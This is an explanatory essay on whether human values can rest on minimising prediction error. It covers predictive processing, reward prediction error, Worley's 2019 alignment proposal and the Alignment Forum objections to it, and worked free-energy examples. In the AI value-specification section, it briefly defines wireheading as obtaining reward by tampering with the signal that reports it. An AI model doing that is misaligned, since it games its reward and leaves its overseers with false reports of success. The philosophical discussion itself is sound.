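# Can human values be grounded in minimising prediction error?

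## Predictions, set points and values

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy. They hold that the brain uses a layered model of the causes of its sensory input to predict that input, and works by reducing the difference between its predictions and the actual input. The idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physiologist who described perception as unconscious inference. Later theorists extended it from perception to movement, then to the regulation of the body and to emotion. Some researchers have proposed that human motivation and values also rest on this one process, and a 2019 proposal added that AI could be aligned with values described in this way. Whether these proposals are right depends largely on what "prediction" and "value" mean, and writers on the subject use both words in more than one sense.

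### A thermostat and a weather forecaster

Suppose someone has set a thermostat to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The thermostat's thermometer is the sensor. The 20 on the dial is the set point, a target value that a control system holds fixed while it acts to bring a measured quantity to that value. The error is the difference between the two temperatures, three degrees. The thermostat acts by switching on the heating, which runs until the room reaches 20 and the error is zero.

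Suppose a weather forecaster predicted yesterday that it would be 20 degrees at noon today, but it is 17. Her error is also three degrees, and she finds it by the same subtraction. She can't warm the air, so she corrects the forecast instead, and the next time she sees the same winds and pressures she will predict a temperature closer to 17.

The error alone does not show whether a state is a prediction or a set point. A prediction, in the strict sense, is revised when the evidence disagrees with it, whereas a thermostat's set point stays fixed and the room has to change to match it.

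A small error is a sign of a good forecast but not of a good set point. The forecaster's errors carry information about the weather, which she can use to improve her forecasts. The thermostat's errors show only how far the room is from the temperature on the dial, not whether that temperature is a sensible one. If a child turns the dial to 35, the thermostat will heat the room to 35 and the error will fall to zero, even though the room is now far too hot.

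A thermostat can also be described as predicting 20 degrees and never revising that prediction. This is consistent with the arithmetic, and much of the literature describes set points this way. The question is whether anything about human values follows from calling a set point a prediction, or whether this just gives goals a new name.

### What predictive processing claims

The brain's model of the world has levels, with higher levels tracking large, slow, general features and lower ones tracking small, fast ones. Each level sends predictions to the level below, and when the signals there don't match, a prediction error (the difference between the predicted and the received signal) travels back up. *The Problems with Prediction*, a philosophical paper on the scope of these theories, gives the example of clanging noises from behind a door marked "KITCHEN". General knowledge about kitchens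 favours pots and pans as the cause, so that is what the listener hears. If a bark followed, the error would force a revision higher up. Most of these predictions are guesses about what the senses are delivering now, rather than about the future.

*Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, a primer on the field by Wiese and Metzinger, describes two ways to get rid of a prediction error: making the model more like the world and making the world more like the model. The forecaster does the first. Bodily movement, on this theory, does the second. Before I scratch my chin, my brain models the hand as already scratching and predicts the signals that muscles and skin would then send. Those signals do not come, since the hand is still in my lap. If the brain simply concluded that the hand is in my lap, the hand would stay there. To move it, the brain must briefly give little weight to the evidence of stillness,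 so that the false hypothesis lasts until reflexes make it true.

The technical name for this weight is precision, the confidence given to a signal or a prediction, measured as the inverse of its variance. Give the forecaster a thermometer that she does not fully trust. Her best estimate of the temperature is then an average of forecast and reading, each weighted by its precision:

estimate = (forecast precision × 20 + reading precision × 17) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

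If her forecast and the thermometer reading have equal precision, she estimates 18.5 degrees. If the reading is nine times as precise as the forecast, her estimate drops to 17.3, and if the forecast is nine times as precise, her estimate is 19.7. If the forecast is 999 times as precise, her estimate is 19.997, and even a reading of 10 degrees would only lower it to 19.99. Her forecast then works like a set point, because the only way left to remove the error is to change the temperature. This is how predictive processing gets from forecasts to goals within one scheme. An optimistic prior is an expectation, held with high precision, that one will be in a good state, which action then makes true.

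Active inference is the formal version of predictive processing, in which the agent also chooses its actions to reduce expected free energy. Free energy is a computable upper bound on surprise, the negative log probability of an observation under the agent's model. These models often contain a preference distribution, a probability distribution over outcomes that encodes what the agent wants rather than what it forecasts. Critics have long asked why an agent built to avoid surprise would not simply shut itself in a dark, silent room, an objection known as the dark room problem.

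*The Problems with Prediction* separates four positions on how much predictive processing explains. From narrowest to widest, the theory covers only some perceptual processes, some processes of perception and action, everything the brain does, or all adaptive behaviour in living things. Grounding human values in prediction error alone requires at least the third position. If other mechanisms in the brain also drive action, some values may come from those. The neural evidence does not settle the matter yet. Predictive processing is a theory of what the brain computes, and Brucklacher, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive processing in neuroscience, computational modeling and psychology*, write that researchers still have major steps to take before they can state precisely how the brain implements it.

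### Bodies and feelings

The best candidates for human set points are in the body. Homeostasis keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within viable limits by correcting deviations. In an example Wiese and Metzinger borrow from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, a person's blood sugar falls, the brain detects the fall, and the person craves something sweet. The body can then remove the error by burning stored fat, or the person can find food and eat it. Revising the expectation to fit lower and lower blood sugar isn't a solution, because the person would die.

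Waiting for a deviation before correcting it is often a poor strategy, however. Allostasis is regulation that anticipates the body's needs, and even a bacterium can do something like it. *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (Van de Cruys, 2017) describes what happens when a mammal swallows the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium responds to the rise in temperature by activating genes that protect it against heat, which is ordinary correction. But it also turns down its genes for breathing oxygen before it reaches the gut, where oxygen is scarce. No single bacterium learned the link between warmth and a coming lack of oxygen; natural selection built it in by acting on whole populations. The link can therefore be revised over generations, but not by an individual cell during its lifetime.

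Valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience. Van de Cruys proposes that it tracks the change in prediction error over time, so that an experience feels good while errors are falling and bad while they are rising. For example, a very cold hiker finds it very pleasant when a hut warms from 12 degrees to 17, even though the air is still three degrees short of comfortable. Somebody who has sat all afternoon at a steady 19 feels nothing in particular. The proposal fits such cases well, but it is a hypothesis about what produces valence, and one can accept that experiences feel good or bad without accepting it.

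Van de Cruys uses "expected" in the wide sense common in this field, which covers both predictions and set points. In one of his examples, someone hears a rattle and predicts a snake. This is a prediction in the strict sense, and the hearer will gladly drop it if the noise turns out to be a loose pipe. He also calls bodily integrity an "expected state", but he holds that tissue damage will never become expected, even when the person knows that the pain is coming. No evidence would change that expectation, so it is a set point. He recognises the difficulty and answers that desires sit higher in the hierarchy and are less flexible than sensory predictions, though he adds that explaining the difference between likely and desired states will take more work. The appeal to lower flexibility seems right, but it reintroduces the contrast between forecaster and thermostat within the theory.

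### Good news and bad news

The phrase "reward prediction error" causes a second confusion. This error behaves quite differently from the one described above, although its name makes it sound like another variety of it.

Suppose a rat has learned to expect two drops of sweet liquid. If three arrive, the reward prediction error is plus one; if one arrives, it is minus one. The sign shows whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, and *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* calls positive reward prediction errors "good news". A sensory error can also have a direction, such as brighter or darker than predicted, but that direction has nothing to do with better or worse. *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* and *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* both distinguish unsigned errors, which register surprise, from signed errors, which also register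 whether the surprise was welcome.

The full definition looks ahead. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from reward, the value of a situation is the sum of present and expected future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, explain how the learner compares successive situations. Written out, the rule is

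reward prediction error = reward now + γ × value of the next situation − value of the present one

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the future. A bell that reliably announces juice therefore produces a positive error when it rings unexpectedly, before any juice has come, because the next situation has become more valuable.

In the macaque recordings that made this idea famous in the 1990s, between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fired more for an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change when a reward came as expected. Dudhabhate and Costa count the basic result among the most replicated in neuroscience, but its interpretation is less settled. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed either the number of drops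 that rats expected or the flavour, and dopamine neurons briefly fired more in both cases. A change of flavour is closer to a sensory surprise than to a larger reward, so sensory and reward prediction errors may share some mechanisms. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) call the term "prediction error" "a little unfortunate", since it suggested that dopamine signals prediction errors of the kind found in predictive coding. They hold that dopamine encodes the precision of inferences about plans, roughly how confident the animal is in its current course of action.

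Whichever account of dopamine is right, an agent that learns from reward prediction errors is trying to get reward, not to make the errors small. The errors shrink during learning because the agent's expectations catch up with the rewards, but an unexpectedly large reward is still welcome, even though it produces a large positive error. So the well-supported finding that brains compute reward prediction errors does not by itself support the claim that what people value is low prediction error.

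### Three things that "value" can mean

In the formula above, value is a quantity that a learning system computes. The 20 on the thermostat's dial is a value in a similar sense, because it is a number that a controller holds. "Value" can also mean what a person wants, or what is good, whether or not anybody wants it.

Fever shows how a set point differs from what a person wants and from what is good. During an infection the brain raises the body's set point for temperature, say to 39 degrees. At 38 the patient shivers and feels cold, although he is hotter than usual, because his body is working to close the one-degree gap. The 39 is a value in the controller's sense, but the patient does not want to be at 39. He wants to be well by Saturday, when his sister gets married. Neither his temperature nor his wishes determine whether it would be good for him to go, given the number of elderly guests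 he could infect.

Arguments that ground values in prediction error tend to start with the set points a controller acts to maintain, where the evidence is strongest, and end with what people want or what is good. The step from set points to wants and the step from wants to what is good each need their own argument. *The Problems with Prediction* describes what goes wrong if the first step is taken too quickly. If forecasts about future states alone drive action, the theory can't distinguish what is probable for an agent from what is valuable to it, yet people do want unlikely things. For example, someone can ask for something hoping for a yes while fully expecting a no.

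We could also understand how people come to value things at all without knowing what they value, or what they should value. Two neighbours own the same model of thermostat; one keeps the house at 16 degrees and the other at 24. An engineer who understands the device completely can explain both houses equally well, so she cannot work out from the mechanism alone which house is set to which temperature. She can find that out by checking the dials, but they won't show her which temperature would be better for the baby in the second house.

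Predictive processing could be in the engineer's position. It might correctly explain how every human value arises and works, yet leave open whether a given person cares more about honesty or kindness. To settle that, it would also need to explain which set points people share, how they acquire them, and what happens when they conflict. Some versions of the theory include such explanations, but they deserve credit for them only as far as evidence supports these additions.

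### Telling a machine what to pursue

For AI, the second question is the pressing one. Value specification means stating what an AI system should pursue precisely enough that pursuing it gives what people want. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* illustrates the desire for machines that do what we mean with a command on an old computer, the Symbolics Lisp Machine. After an error, the user could type "DWIM", short for "Do What I Mean", and the machine would try to work out the intended instruction. It succeeded surprisingly often, but the range of things a programmer might have meant was small. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that nobody can list in advance all the possible uses and outputs of present-day general-purpose models. A wrong target could also do great harm. According to *Clarifying Value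 Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), the real existential risk is that an agent could have any goal at all, since almost none of the possible goals would lead to behaviour friendly to humanity.

Three terms come up whenever people discuss how to choose the target:

- Inverse reinforcement learning is inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, as a visitor might work out the setting of a hidden dial by noting when the heating comes on.
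- Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target; a landlord whom inspectors judge by the temperature in the hallway will heat the hallway.
- Wireheading is obtaining reward by tampering with the signal that reports it, as if a thermostat could warm its own thermometer and leave the room cold.

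## The 2019 proposal and the objections to it

An observer has to assume a good deal to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Someone who buys cigarettes every morning may want them, or may want to give up and keep failing, and the purchases look the same either way. To tell the two apart, the observer needs a view about what counts as a mistake for that person. Alignment researchers call such a view a normative assumption. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, has argued that nobody can learn human values without making some normative assumptions. G Gordon Worley III, who writes on AI alignment, agreed. In 2019 he posted a proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, that would keep these assumptions close to something neuroscientists can measure. He suggested that human values rest on the brain's minimisation of prediction error.

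### A mind built from controllers

Worley describes the mind as a hierarchy of negative feedback controllers, each of which acts to cancel a deviation, as a thermostat does. Each controller acts to minimise the error in predicting its own input, and some of its "predictions" are very strong, perhaps impossible to revise. It sends a positive signal when the error is low, a negative one when the error is high, and a neutral one when it has too little information for either. These signals travel up the hierarchy, where people experience them and call the experiences "good", "bad" and "neutral". On this account, good and bad are natural categories, but they come from how a brain deals with the world and are not features of the world outside it.

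Worley listed some consequences of the proposal. Familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict, and people feel a loss when those things change. Someone whose behaviour is hard to predict seems creepy. Desire is the feeling of noticing a large error while the brain acts to reduce it by bringing about some input. Aversion is the same, except that the brain acts to keep the input away. Mixed feelings arise when several controllers send opposite signals at once, as they might in a woman who leaves a dull job among old friends for a better one among strangers. He also sketched an account of mental illness, attributing it to badly placed thresholds between good and bad, set points that still fit a person's old circumstances, and faulty input from the senses or memory.

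He claimed five advantages for this theory over inferring values from behaviour. It is simple, because one repeated mechanism produces the complexity, whereas the behavioural approach needs many modifications to match what people do. It requires little inference, because if the theory is entirely right, errors can only come from measuring what neurons do. It captures a person's internal state and not just its outward effects. It applies to irrational agents as well as rational ones. Finally, it is flexible, because researchers could translate work based on it into the terms of a better theory of the brain if one came along.

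The claim about inference matters most for AI because of Goodhart's law. Worley expected a superintelligent system to optimise a measure so hard that any gap between it and what people care about would become dangerous. He thought inferring hidden values from outward behaviour left a large gap.

He compared the theory's standing to that of evolutionary psychology, where it is easy to make up a plausible story for almost any trait, and said he was not in a position to test whether the brain contains controllers of this kind.

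### Parsimony and meditation

Most of the discussion took place in the comments under the post. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, wrote that he had repeatedly tried to understand why people liked predictive processing but had found their reasons unconvincing. He asked Worley for the arguments in favour.

Worley gave two main reasons. The first was parsimony. He thought that controllers are about the simplest things anyone could reasonably call alive or conscious, and that the simplest thing a controller can do with an input, other than ignore it, is check how far it is from a set point. If valence has a simple origin, this check is a natural place to look for it. The second reason came from Buddhist psychology. The Abhidharma, a body of texts that analyses the mind into its elements, holds that a positive, negative or neutral feeling immediately follows every contact between the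 senses and the world. Worley had noticed something similar in his own meditation, and he concluded that a theory of value has to explain why every experience has valence.

Demski more or less accepted the observation about experience. He took it as some evidence for a hierarchy of thermostats, but not for the view that their set points are predictions. In an artificial neural network, signals run one way and corrections run the other, and the corrections concern prediction only if the network was trained to predict. A brain could likewise contain many controllers that pass each other targets and errors, and make its predictions somewhere else.

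He also doubted that meditation could reveal individual controllers. People have no direct access to most of what happens in their neural circuits, and they can report only a summary passed up the hierarchy. So even if every low-level controller sends a signal, a meditator might not notice it. Worley called this a good point and hoped that better brain imaging would settle it. Until it does, the evidence from meditation supports a claim about what experience is like, but very little about the mechanism.

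### Good surprises and bad routines

Jessica Taylor, who has also worked on alignment, objected that good things can be unpredictable, such as creative work, children, and people with initiative who surprise you in a good way. She added that boring routines, highly derivative art and solitary confinement are predictable and bad. She asked what would falsify the theory if these cases did not.

The hardest objection is solitary confinement, a real-life version of the dark room problem. A prisoner in a bare cell can predict what he will see from hour to hour. If low prediction error were enough to make an experience good, he would be among the most contented people.

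Worley replied first that some set points update slowly or never, so people keep doing things that a pure minimiser of surprise would avoid. On this view, the prisoner's need for company is a set point that no amount of experience in the cell will lower. His second reply was that surprise is bad in itself, but the brain can contain controllers whose set point is a certain amount of surprise. These controllers send a positive signal when a surprise occurs, and if that signal outweighs the negative ones, the combined effect feels good. He admitted that such explanations bordered on just-so stories, because nobody yet had the evidence to check them.

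Demski pointed out that programmers have often found it useful to reward reinforcement learning agents for entering unpredictable states, since an agent that seeks surprises learns more. He thought evolution may well have done the same, and saw no reason why it would have done the opposite. Defenders of prediction error sometimes answer that a minimiser also has a reason to learn, because it needs to know how to avoid surprises. Demski agreed, but replied that this motive is strictly weaker than that of an agent that likes surprises, so a minimiser would tend to explore too little.

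To explain exploration, Worley suggested a controller that monitors the others. It counts the good and bad signals they send and has a set point for the number of bad ones. If it counts too few bad signals for a while, it sends some of its own, which the person feels as restlessness.

Demski thought the rest of the system would outweigh this controller. Suppose ten controllers each send a signal of −1 when a tourist considers turning into an unfamiliar street. The restless controller must contribute more than +10 before she turns, and it must do so at every corner, while all the other parts of the system steer away from error. Such weights are possible, but then the part that makes her explore works against error minimisation, the principle that was supposed to explain exploration.

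Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, because if people sought the greatest possible error, they would enjoy the static on an untuned television. He thought it more likely that curiosity follows the rate at which error changes. People enjoy something orderly while they are still working it out, and the enjoyment fades once they have done so. Music stays enjoyable for longer because it keeps setting up expectations and breaking them in ways that a deeper pattern explains. This is close to Van de Cruys's proposal about valence, although Demski offered it as only one part of human values.

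Theories that base pleasure on the level of error and theories that base it on the rate of change lead to opposite expectations. When a crossword solver fills in the last clue, she has no errors left, so a theory based on the level implies that this is the best moment and that it should stay good for as long as she looks at the completed grid. A theory based on the rate implies that the pleasure comes from solving, which fits better with the fact that people throw finished crosswords away.

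The untuned television is also a problem for Worley's monitoring controller. An hour of static is highly unpredictable, so it should meet the controller's set point for surprise and cure restlessness, but it probably wouldn't. Worley could reply that the set point is for surprises one can learn from, and he might be right, but then he would be adopting Demski's account of curiosity and describing it as a controller.

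### What looks like a love of the familiar

People do often choose what they know, but this is weak support for the theory, as the comment headed *It’s Easy to Overestimate The Degree to which Agents Minimize Prediction Error* explains. Almost any agent that has learned its environment well will repeat itself, whatever its goals, because it has found out what works. Demski used his own meals as an example. He likes variety but eats the same foods quite often, because he has found dishes he enjoys and rotates between them. An observer might wrongly conclude that he likes familiarity.

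The point applies more widely, since chess masters are familiar with their openings and burglars with their methods. If agents form habits whether or not they care about predictability, we can't tell from their habits whether they care about it. Demski did not deny that familiarity by itself has some appeal for people. Measuring how much would require experiments in which the familiar option is not also the one that has worked best so far.

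The same reasoning explains why people sometimes confuse "good" with "normal", or "bad" with "weird". Common practices are usually common because people have found them useful, so what is normal tends to be good, and the two are easy to confuse. This confusion also appears to support the proposal because we would expect it if the same signal lay behind both.

Demski's most direct objection was that people distinguish between predicting something and wanting it, and that the two have different effects on what a person does. Suppose a man at a party predicts that the last train will run. He stays until ten to midnight and doesn't look up the price of a taxi. If he only wants the train to run, he thinks about the ways it might not, so he checks the timetable, leaves early, and asks whether anyone is driving his way. Other people need to know which he means when he talks about the train, particularly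 if they plan to travel with him. People also worry about wishful thinking, in which someone predicts something because they want it.

Worley said he had no satisfying answer to this. He tentatively suggested that goals and beliefs have a common basis, but that goals are expressed through signals that lead to speech and movement, and beliefs through internal events. Demski replied that neither is closer to action than the other. A person can hold a nearly impossible goal for years without acting on it, while the belief that something has just moved behind the curtain makes her jump at once. The objection seems right. A theory in which goals and beliefs are the same kind of state has to explain why people get into trouble when they treat them as the same.

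### The concession

One commenter thought that much of the argument came from the word "prediction". A model is a prediction if someone adjusts it to fit reality, as a forecaster does, but an intention if reality has to fit it. The commenter found that Worley's theory made good sense if "set point" replaced "prediction" wherever the supposed prediction was fixed.

Worley agreed, saying he was happy to talk in terms of set points and assumed he had picked up the other usage from the literature. He wrote to Demski that what he was really thinking of looked more and more like "generic homeostatic control systems".

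Academic defenders of predictive processing have made much the same mistake as he did. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone describe how these defenders answer the dark room problem with optimistic priors about full bellies and stable blood sugar. The commenter's point applies to those priors as well.

The concession changes the proposal's substance as well as its wording. Demski pointed out that many animals get far less sex than would satisfy them, and that sugar was similarly scarce for most of human evolution. If an animal's satiation level were a prediction, it would be wrong for most individuals in every generation. It can still be an excellent set point, because natural selection favoured it for the offspring it led to and not for its accuracy. Predictive accuracy therefore doesn't explain why the set point is where it is.

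Worley answered that error minimisation is local. Each controller reduces the error in its own input, and the whole person need not end up living predictably. He guessed that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists largely of controllers that revise their predictions freely, while older parts hold set points that evolution fixed because they favoured survival and reproduction. In his account, the neocortex influences the rest of the brain only through narrow channels, so it can't turn people into true minimisers of prediction error. This is a reasonable picture of the brain, but in it prediction serves goals that come from elsewhere. Demski also doubted that such a system would plan ahead to satisfy its fixed set points. Whether it would depends on the mathematics of these models.

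Another commenter suggested that people may well be stacks of controllers, one of which may keep expectations in line with reality because accurate expectations are useful. Others would regulate blood sugar, or how much company or variety a person has. These would resemble the predictive controller only because evolution reuses its designs, but somebody who understood the predictive controller first could conclude from the resemblance that everything is about prediction.

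### From prediction error to valence

Worley later moved towards the concession. In the follow-up *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, he wrote that his central claim was that human values are rooted in valence, and that predictive coding had helped him find this position but was not central to it. He drew his evidence from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who had collected findings that suggest the brain has a single system for valence. The painkiller Tylenol, for example, dulls grief and pleasure as well as physical pain, and a moderate pain can feel pleasant if the person was expecting a worse one.

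Carruthers and Worley draw different conclusions from this evidence. Carruthers holds that valence represents value, much as a visual experience represents a colour. Worley thinks this gets the order wrong, because it explains valence, which is simple, in terms of value, which is more complicated. He thinks the brain constructs values out of valence, and that what people call their values is the experience of adding up many valence signals. The evidence about painkillers fits both views equally well.

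He also set out a formal model. Each controller in a person's brain assigns a number, its valence, to the state of the world as the person perceives it. A further function combines these numbers into one:

score of a state = combination of (valence from controller 1, valence from controller 2, and so on)

The person prefers whichever state has the higher score, and Worley defines an aligned AI by how its utility function relates to these scores. Prediction error does not appear in the model. Worley intended the model to make sense even if the control-system picture was false, provided that people do construct values from valence. When a reader asked where positive valence comes from, he answered that it comes from minimising prediction error, which he called "a fancy way to say" that a controller is moving towards its set point. Movement towards a set point is also a rate of change, whereas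 the original proposal tied the good signal to the level of error.

*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (Worley, 2020), published the following March, still included prediction error. It defines values as the inputs to the process that generates a person's decisions. Worley's best guess is that these inputs are valence, and his "best best guess" is valence as modelled by the minimisation of prediction error. In a comment, Charlie Steiner granted that the brain plausibly computes a single currency for rating decisions, but denied that this made the currency human values. He argued that what people mean by values belongs to a higher level of description. His objection concerns the step from set points to wants, and Worley agreed that neuroscience alone would not complete it.

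### Choosing the set points afterwards

The answer to Taylor's question about what would falsify the theory depends on the version. If "prediction" is meant strictly and "good" means a low level of error, her examples falsify it. The prisoner is miserable although he can predict his day almost perfectly.

The version with set points is consistent with her examples, but as stated so far it would be consistent with any others too. Suppose somebody gives an evening walk a score of 10, a film 7 and an evening of tax returns 2. If the set point is 10, the errors are 0, 3 and 8, and a person who minimises error will go for the walk. If they had given the tax returns the highest score instead, they would minimise error by doing their taxes. The same subtraction works for any set of scores that has a highest one, so the claim that people minimise some error means only that they pick what they rank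 highest. Demski argued on grounds of parsimony that anyone who models human values as error relative to a skewed prediction still has to specify the skew, which contains everything that distinguishes one person's values from another's. He suggested that it would be at least as simple to speak of minimising "some kind of error" and leave prediction out.

This also weakens some of the advantages Worley claimed. The mechanism is simple, but the list of set points may be as long and untidy as the list of human wants it replaces. Finding the set points inside the brain may also be no easier than inferring goals from behaviour. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the 2020 agenda, said it was not obvious that modelling whatever generates a thing is easier than modelling the thing itself. He finds humans much easier to model than evolution, for example. Worley accepted that modelling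 the generator is harder, but he was betting that the easier approaches would fail.

He also recognised the difficulty about evidence. In his agenda's notes, he writes that many models fit the same data, and that researchers in this area often find themselves "explaining rather than predicting".

At least part of the idea can be falsified, though. A claim about a set point is testable if someone can measure the set point without relying on the behaviour it is meant to explain. Body temperature meets this condition, because a doctor who knows how far a fever has raised the set point can predict when the patient will stop shivering. A controller for surprise could meet it too, if it existed. Someone would have to measure how much surprise a given person needs, then show that she looks for more after a dull week and less after an eventful one, whether or not the surprises taught her anything.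 Worley's claim that valence is a single signal, sent by every controller and always tied to a deviation, can also be tested, and it would be false if some pleasures involved no deviation. But nobody in the discussion could name an independently measured set point for honesty, or for wanting one's children to do well.

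## Mathematical models of goals as predictions

Engineers had a mathematical account of set points long before neuroscientists began to call them predictions. In 1973 William Powers, a physicist by training, applied it to people and animals in *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Like Worley after him, he described the mind as a hierarchy of controllers, each holding a perception at a set point, which he called a reference value. For example, a driver in a gusting crosswind constantly adjusts the wheel to keep the view of the lane ahead nearly the same.

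Powers's reference values are targets, not forecasts. A driver who hits black ice may be sure the car is about to leave the road, but her reference value is still the middle of the lane. Controllers lower in the hierarchy get their reference values from the ones above, so the controller for the car's position sets a target for the angle of the steering wheel, and the controller for the wheel sets targets for the muscles in her arms. Powers put bodily quantities at the root of the system, with reference values that an animal inherits. If these quantities stay off target for long, the animal changes its other controllers more or less at random until a change brings the quantities back.

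### How a prediction becomes a set point

Suppose a woman is out in the cold and her temperature would settle at 35 degrees if her body did nothing about it. Her set point is 37. A simple controller produces heat in proportion to the error, and the number that fixes the proportion is its gain:

degrees of heating = gain × (37 − temperature)

Her temperature is then 35 plus the heating, and solving for it gives

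temperature = (gain × 37 + 35) ÷ (gain + 1)

With a gain of 1 she ends up at 36 degrees, and with a gain of 99 she ends up at 36.98.

Now replace the controller with a predictor. Her brain expects a temperature of 37 before it has any evidence (statisticians call such an expectation a prior), a sensor reports 35, and the brain has to settle on an estimate. If errors around both numbers follow a bell curve, the best estimate is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

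½ × prior precision × (estimate − 37)² + ½ × reading precision × (estimate − 35)²

Each term is a squared error, weighted by the confidence in the number it refers to. Moving the estimate towards 37 shrinks one term and enlarges the other. The sum is lowest where the two pulls balance:

prior precision × (37 − estimate) = reading precision × (estimate − 35)

Solving for the estimate gives the same kind of weighted average that the weather forecaster used:

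estimate = (prior precision × 37 + reading precision × 35) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

If the precisions are equal, the estimate is 36. If the prior is 99 times as precise as the reading, the estimate is 36.98.

These numbers match the controller's because the two formulas are the same, except that the ratio of the precisions replaces the gain. But the controller has warmed the woman to 36.98 degrees, while the predictor has only estimated her temperature at 36.98 when it is still 35. If nothing else happens, she could freeze without noticing anything wrong.

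The predictor starts to work as a controller once it can also change the reading. With the precise prior, the estimate is 1.98 degrees above the reading, and adjusting it further cannot make the sum smaller. But if shivering raises the reading to 36, the sum falls to a quarter of what it was, and at 37 it is zero. The pressure to act depends on the gap between the estimate and the reading, which is 1 degree when the precisions are equal, 1.98 when the prior is 99 times as precise, and 2 in the limit where the estimate never leaves 37. In that limit, the prediction is a set point that evidence cannot change, and the gap equals the error that a thermostat would act on.

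The prior's precision has to be infinite, because enough evidence will shift a prior of any finite precision. If the brain treats each new reading as further evidence about the same constant temperature, 99 readings of 35 weigh as much as the prior, and the estimate is back at 36. At one reading a minute, this takes less than two hours. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum mention the possibility of a prediction so precise that no amount of error would revise it. A modeller can also exempt the prior from learning. In either case, the prior is no longer strictly a prediction.

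If an optimistic prior of this kind makes someone's brain always estimate her temperature as near 37°C, she can't tell how cold she is. Junker and colleagues point out that more recent models avoid this problem by keeping the agent's estimate of its situation separate from its preferences, so it can believe that it is at 35°C while preferring to be at 37°C.

### A locked belief or a plan

Shivering is a reflex, but much of what people do to reach their goals takes longer and increases the error before reducing it. Suppose the woman is sheltering behind a rock, ten minutes downwind of a warm hut. If she stays there, her temperature will remain at 35 degrees. If she walks to the hut, it will drop to 34.8 before she warms up. If she acts to reduce her current error, she will stay behind the rock, because walking to the hut would first increase it.

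Demski argued that freezing one prediction in a hierarchy that learns to predict would probably produce a model of the world that is locked into a belief, rather than a system that plans to make the belief true. In such a hierarchy, the error of each prediction is used to make that prediction more accurate for the moment it concerned. It does not train the system to act now so that later inputs will be easier to predict. To get plans, another part of the system would have to work as a reinforcement learner, with the frozen part's error as its negative reward, and parts of a predictive hierarchy don't normally work that way.

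Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how brains learn, thought that this argument did not fully hold if the predictions concern memorised sequences. Someone who thinks the people around them are about to sing "Happy Birthday" is directly predicting only the next moment, but is implicitly predicting the next thirty seconds as well, so the error signal is partly about the future. Byrnes agreed that such a system would not scheme to make its inputs easier to predict in general. But it might tend to make the future match the sequence it had already predicted, which is what a controller with a distant goal has to do. He added that he might be confused about this.

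His reply works best for practised sequences. If the woman has often walked into the wind and then got warm in a hut, the drop to 34.8 is part of the sequence she predicts, so it need not stop her. On her first winter walk she has no such memory, so she would have to put the sequence together from parts, and she could just as well predict an afternoon behind the rock. He still has to explain why she acts out the sequence that ends in the hut.

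Another commenter suggested that the brain has one planning process, which older systems such as hunger influence by sending error signals about planned futures as well as present conditions. Demski asked how these systems would gain or lose influence. If credit goes to whichever system is active when a reward arrives, those that work towards distant rewards lose influence to those that pursue immediate ones. The commenter, however, had meant that the systems act as a committee that rewards a single planner. Active inference also uses a planner that scores whole sequences of actions, with a version of free energy as the score.

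### Surprise and free energy

Surprise here is a technical term for the negative log probability of an observation, and it doesn't require anyone to feel surprised. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An observation with probability 1 has a surprise of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.05 has 3.00 nats.

To calculate the surprise of an observation, an agent would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways in which it could have come about. In a realistic model there are far too many of these. Free energy avoids the problem by using the agent's current beliefs about the causes, whatever they are:

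free energy = average, over the agent's beliefs, of ln (belief in a cause ÷ joint probability of that cause and the observation)

A man standing outside a kitchen thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it contains food. If it does, he will smell toast with probability 0.8, and if it does not, with probability 0.1. The overall probability of the smell is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, so smelling toast has a surprise of 0.53 nats. He smells toast. If he keeps his belief at 0.7, his free energy is 0.85. If he raises it to 0.95, as Bayes's rule requires, his free energy falls to 0.53, and no other belief would make it lower. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprise. Perception can reduce free energy until it equals the surprise, and only a different observation could reduce it further.

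*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) also divides free energy in another way. One part measures how badly the agent's beliefs explain the observation, and the other, called complexity, measures how far the agent has moved from its earlier beliefs. When the man ignores the toast, the whole 0.85 comes from bad explanation. When he revises his belief to 0.95, bad explanation contributes 0.33 and complexity contributes 0.20. Changing a belief therefore lowers free energy only if it improves the explanation by more than it adds in complexity.

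### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the free energy theory, has faced the same objection for years. *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes an early paper in which he and his co-authors report that friends and colleagues always respond to the theory by asking whether they should close their eyes or find a dark room. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has raised the objection more recently.

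Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the dark-room problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. They reply that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on the room. A dark room provides very uniform input, but a creature whose model predicts that it will be fed and in company would find that input highly surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* formalises this as the difference between H[S], the average unpredictability of the input by itself, and H[S|m], the average surprise of the input given a model m.

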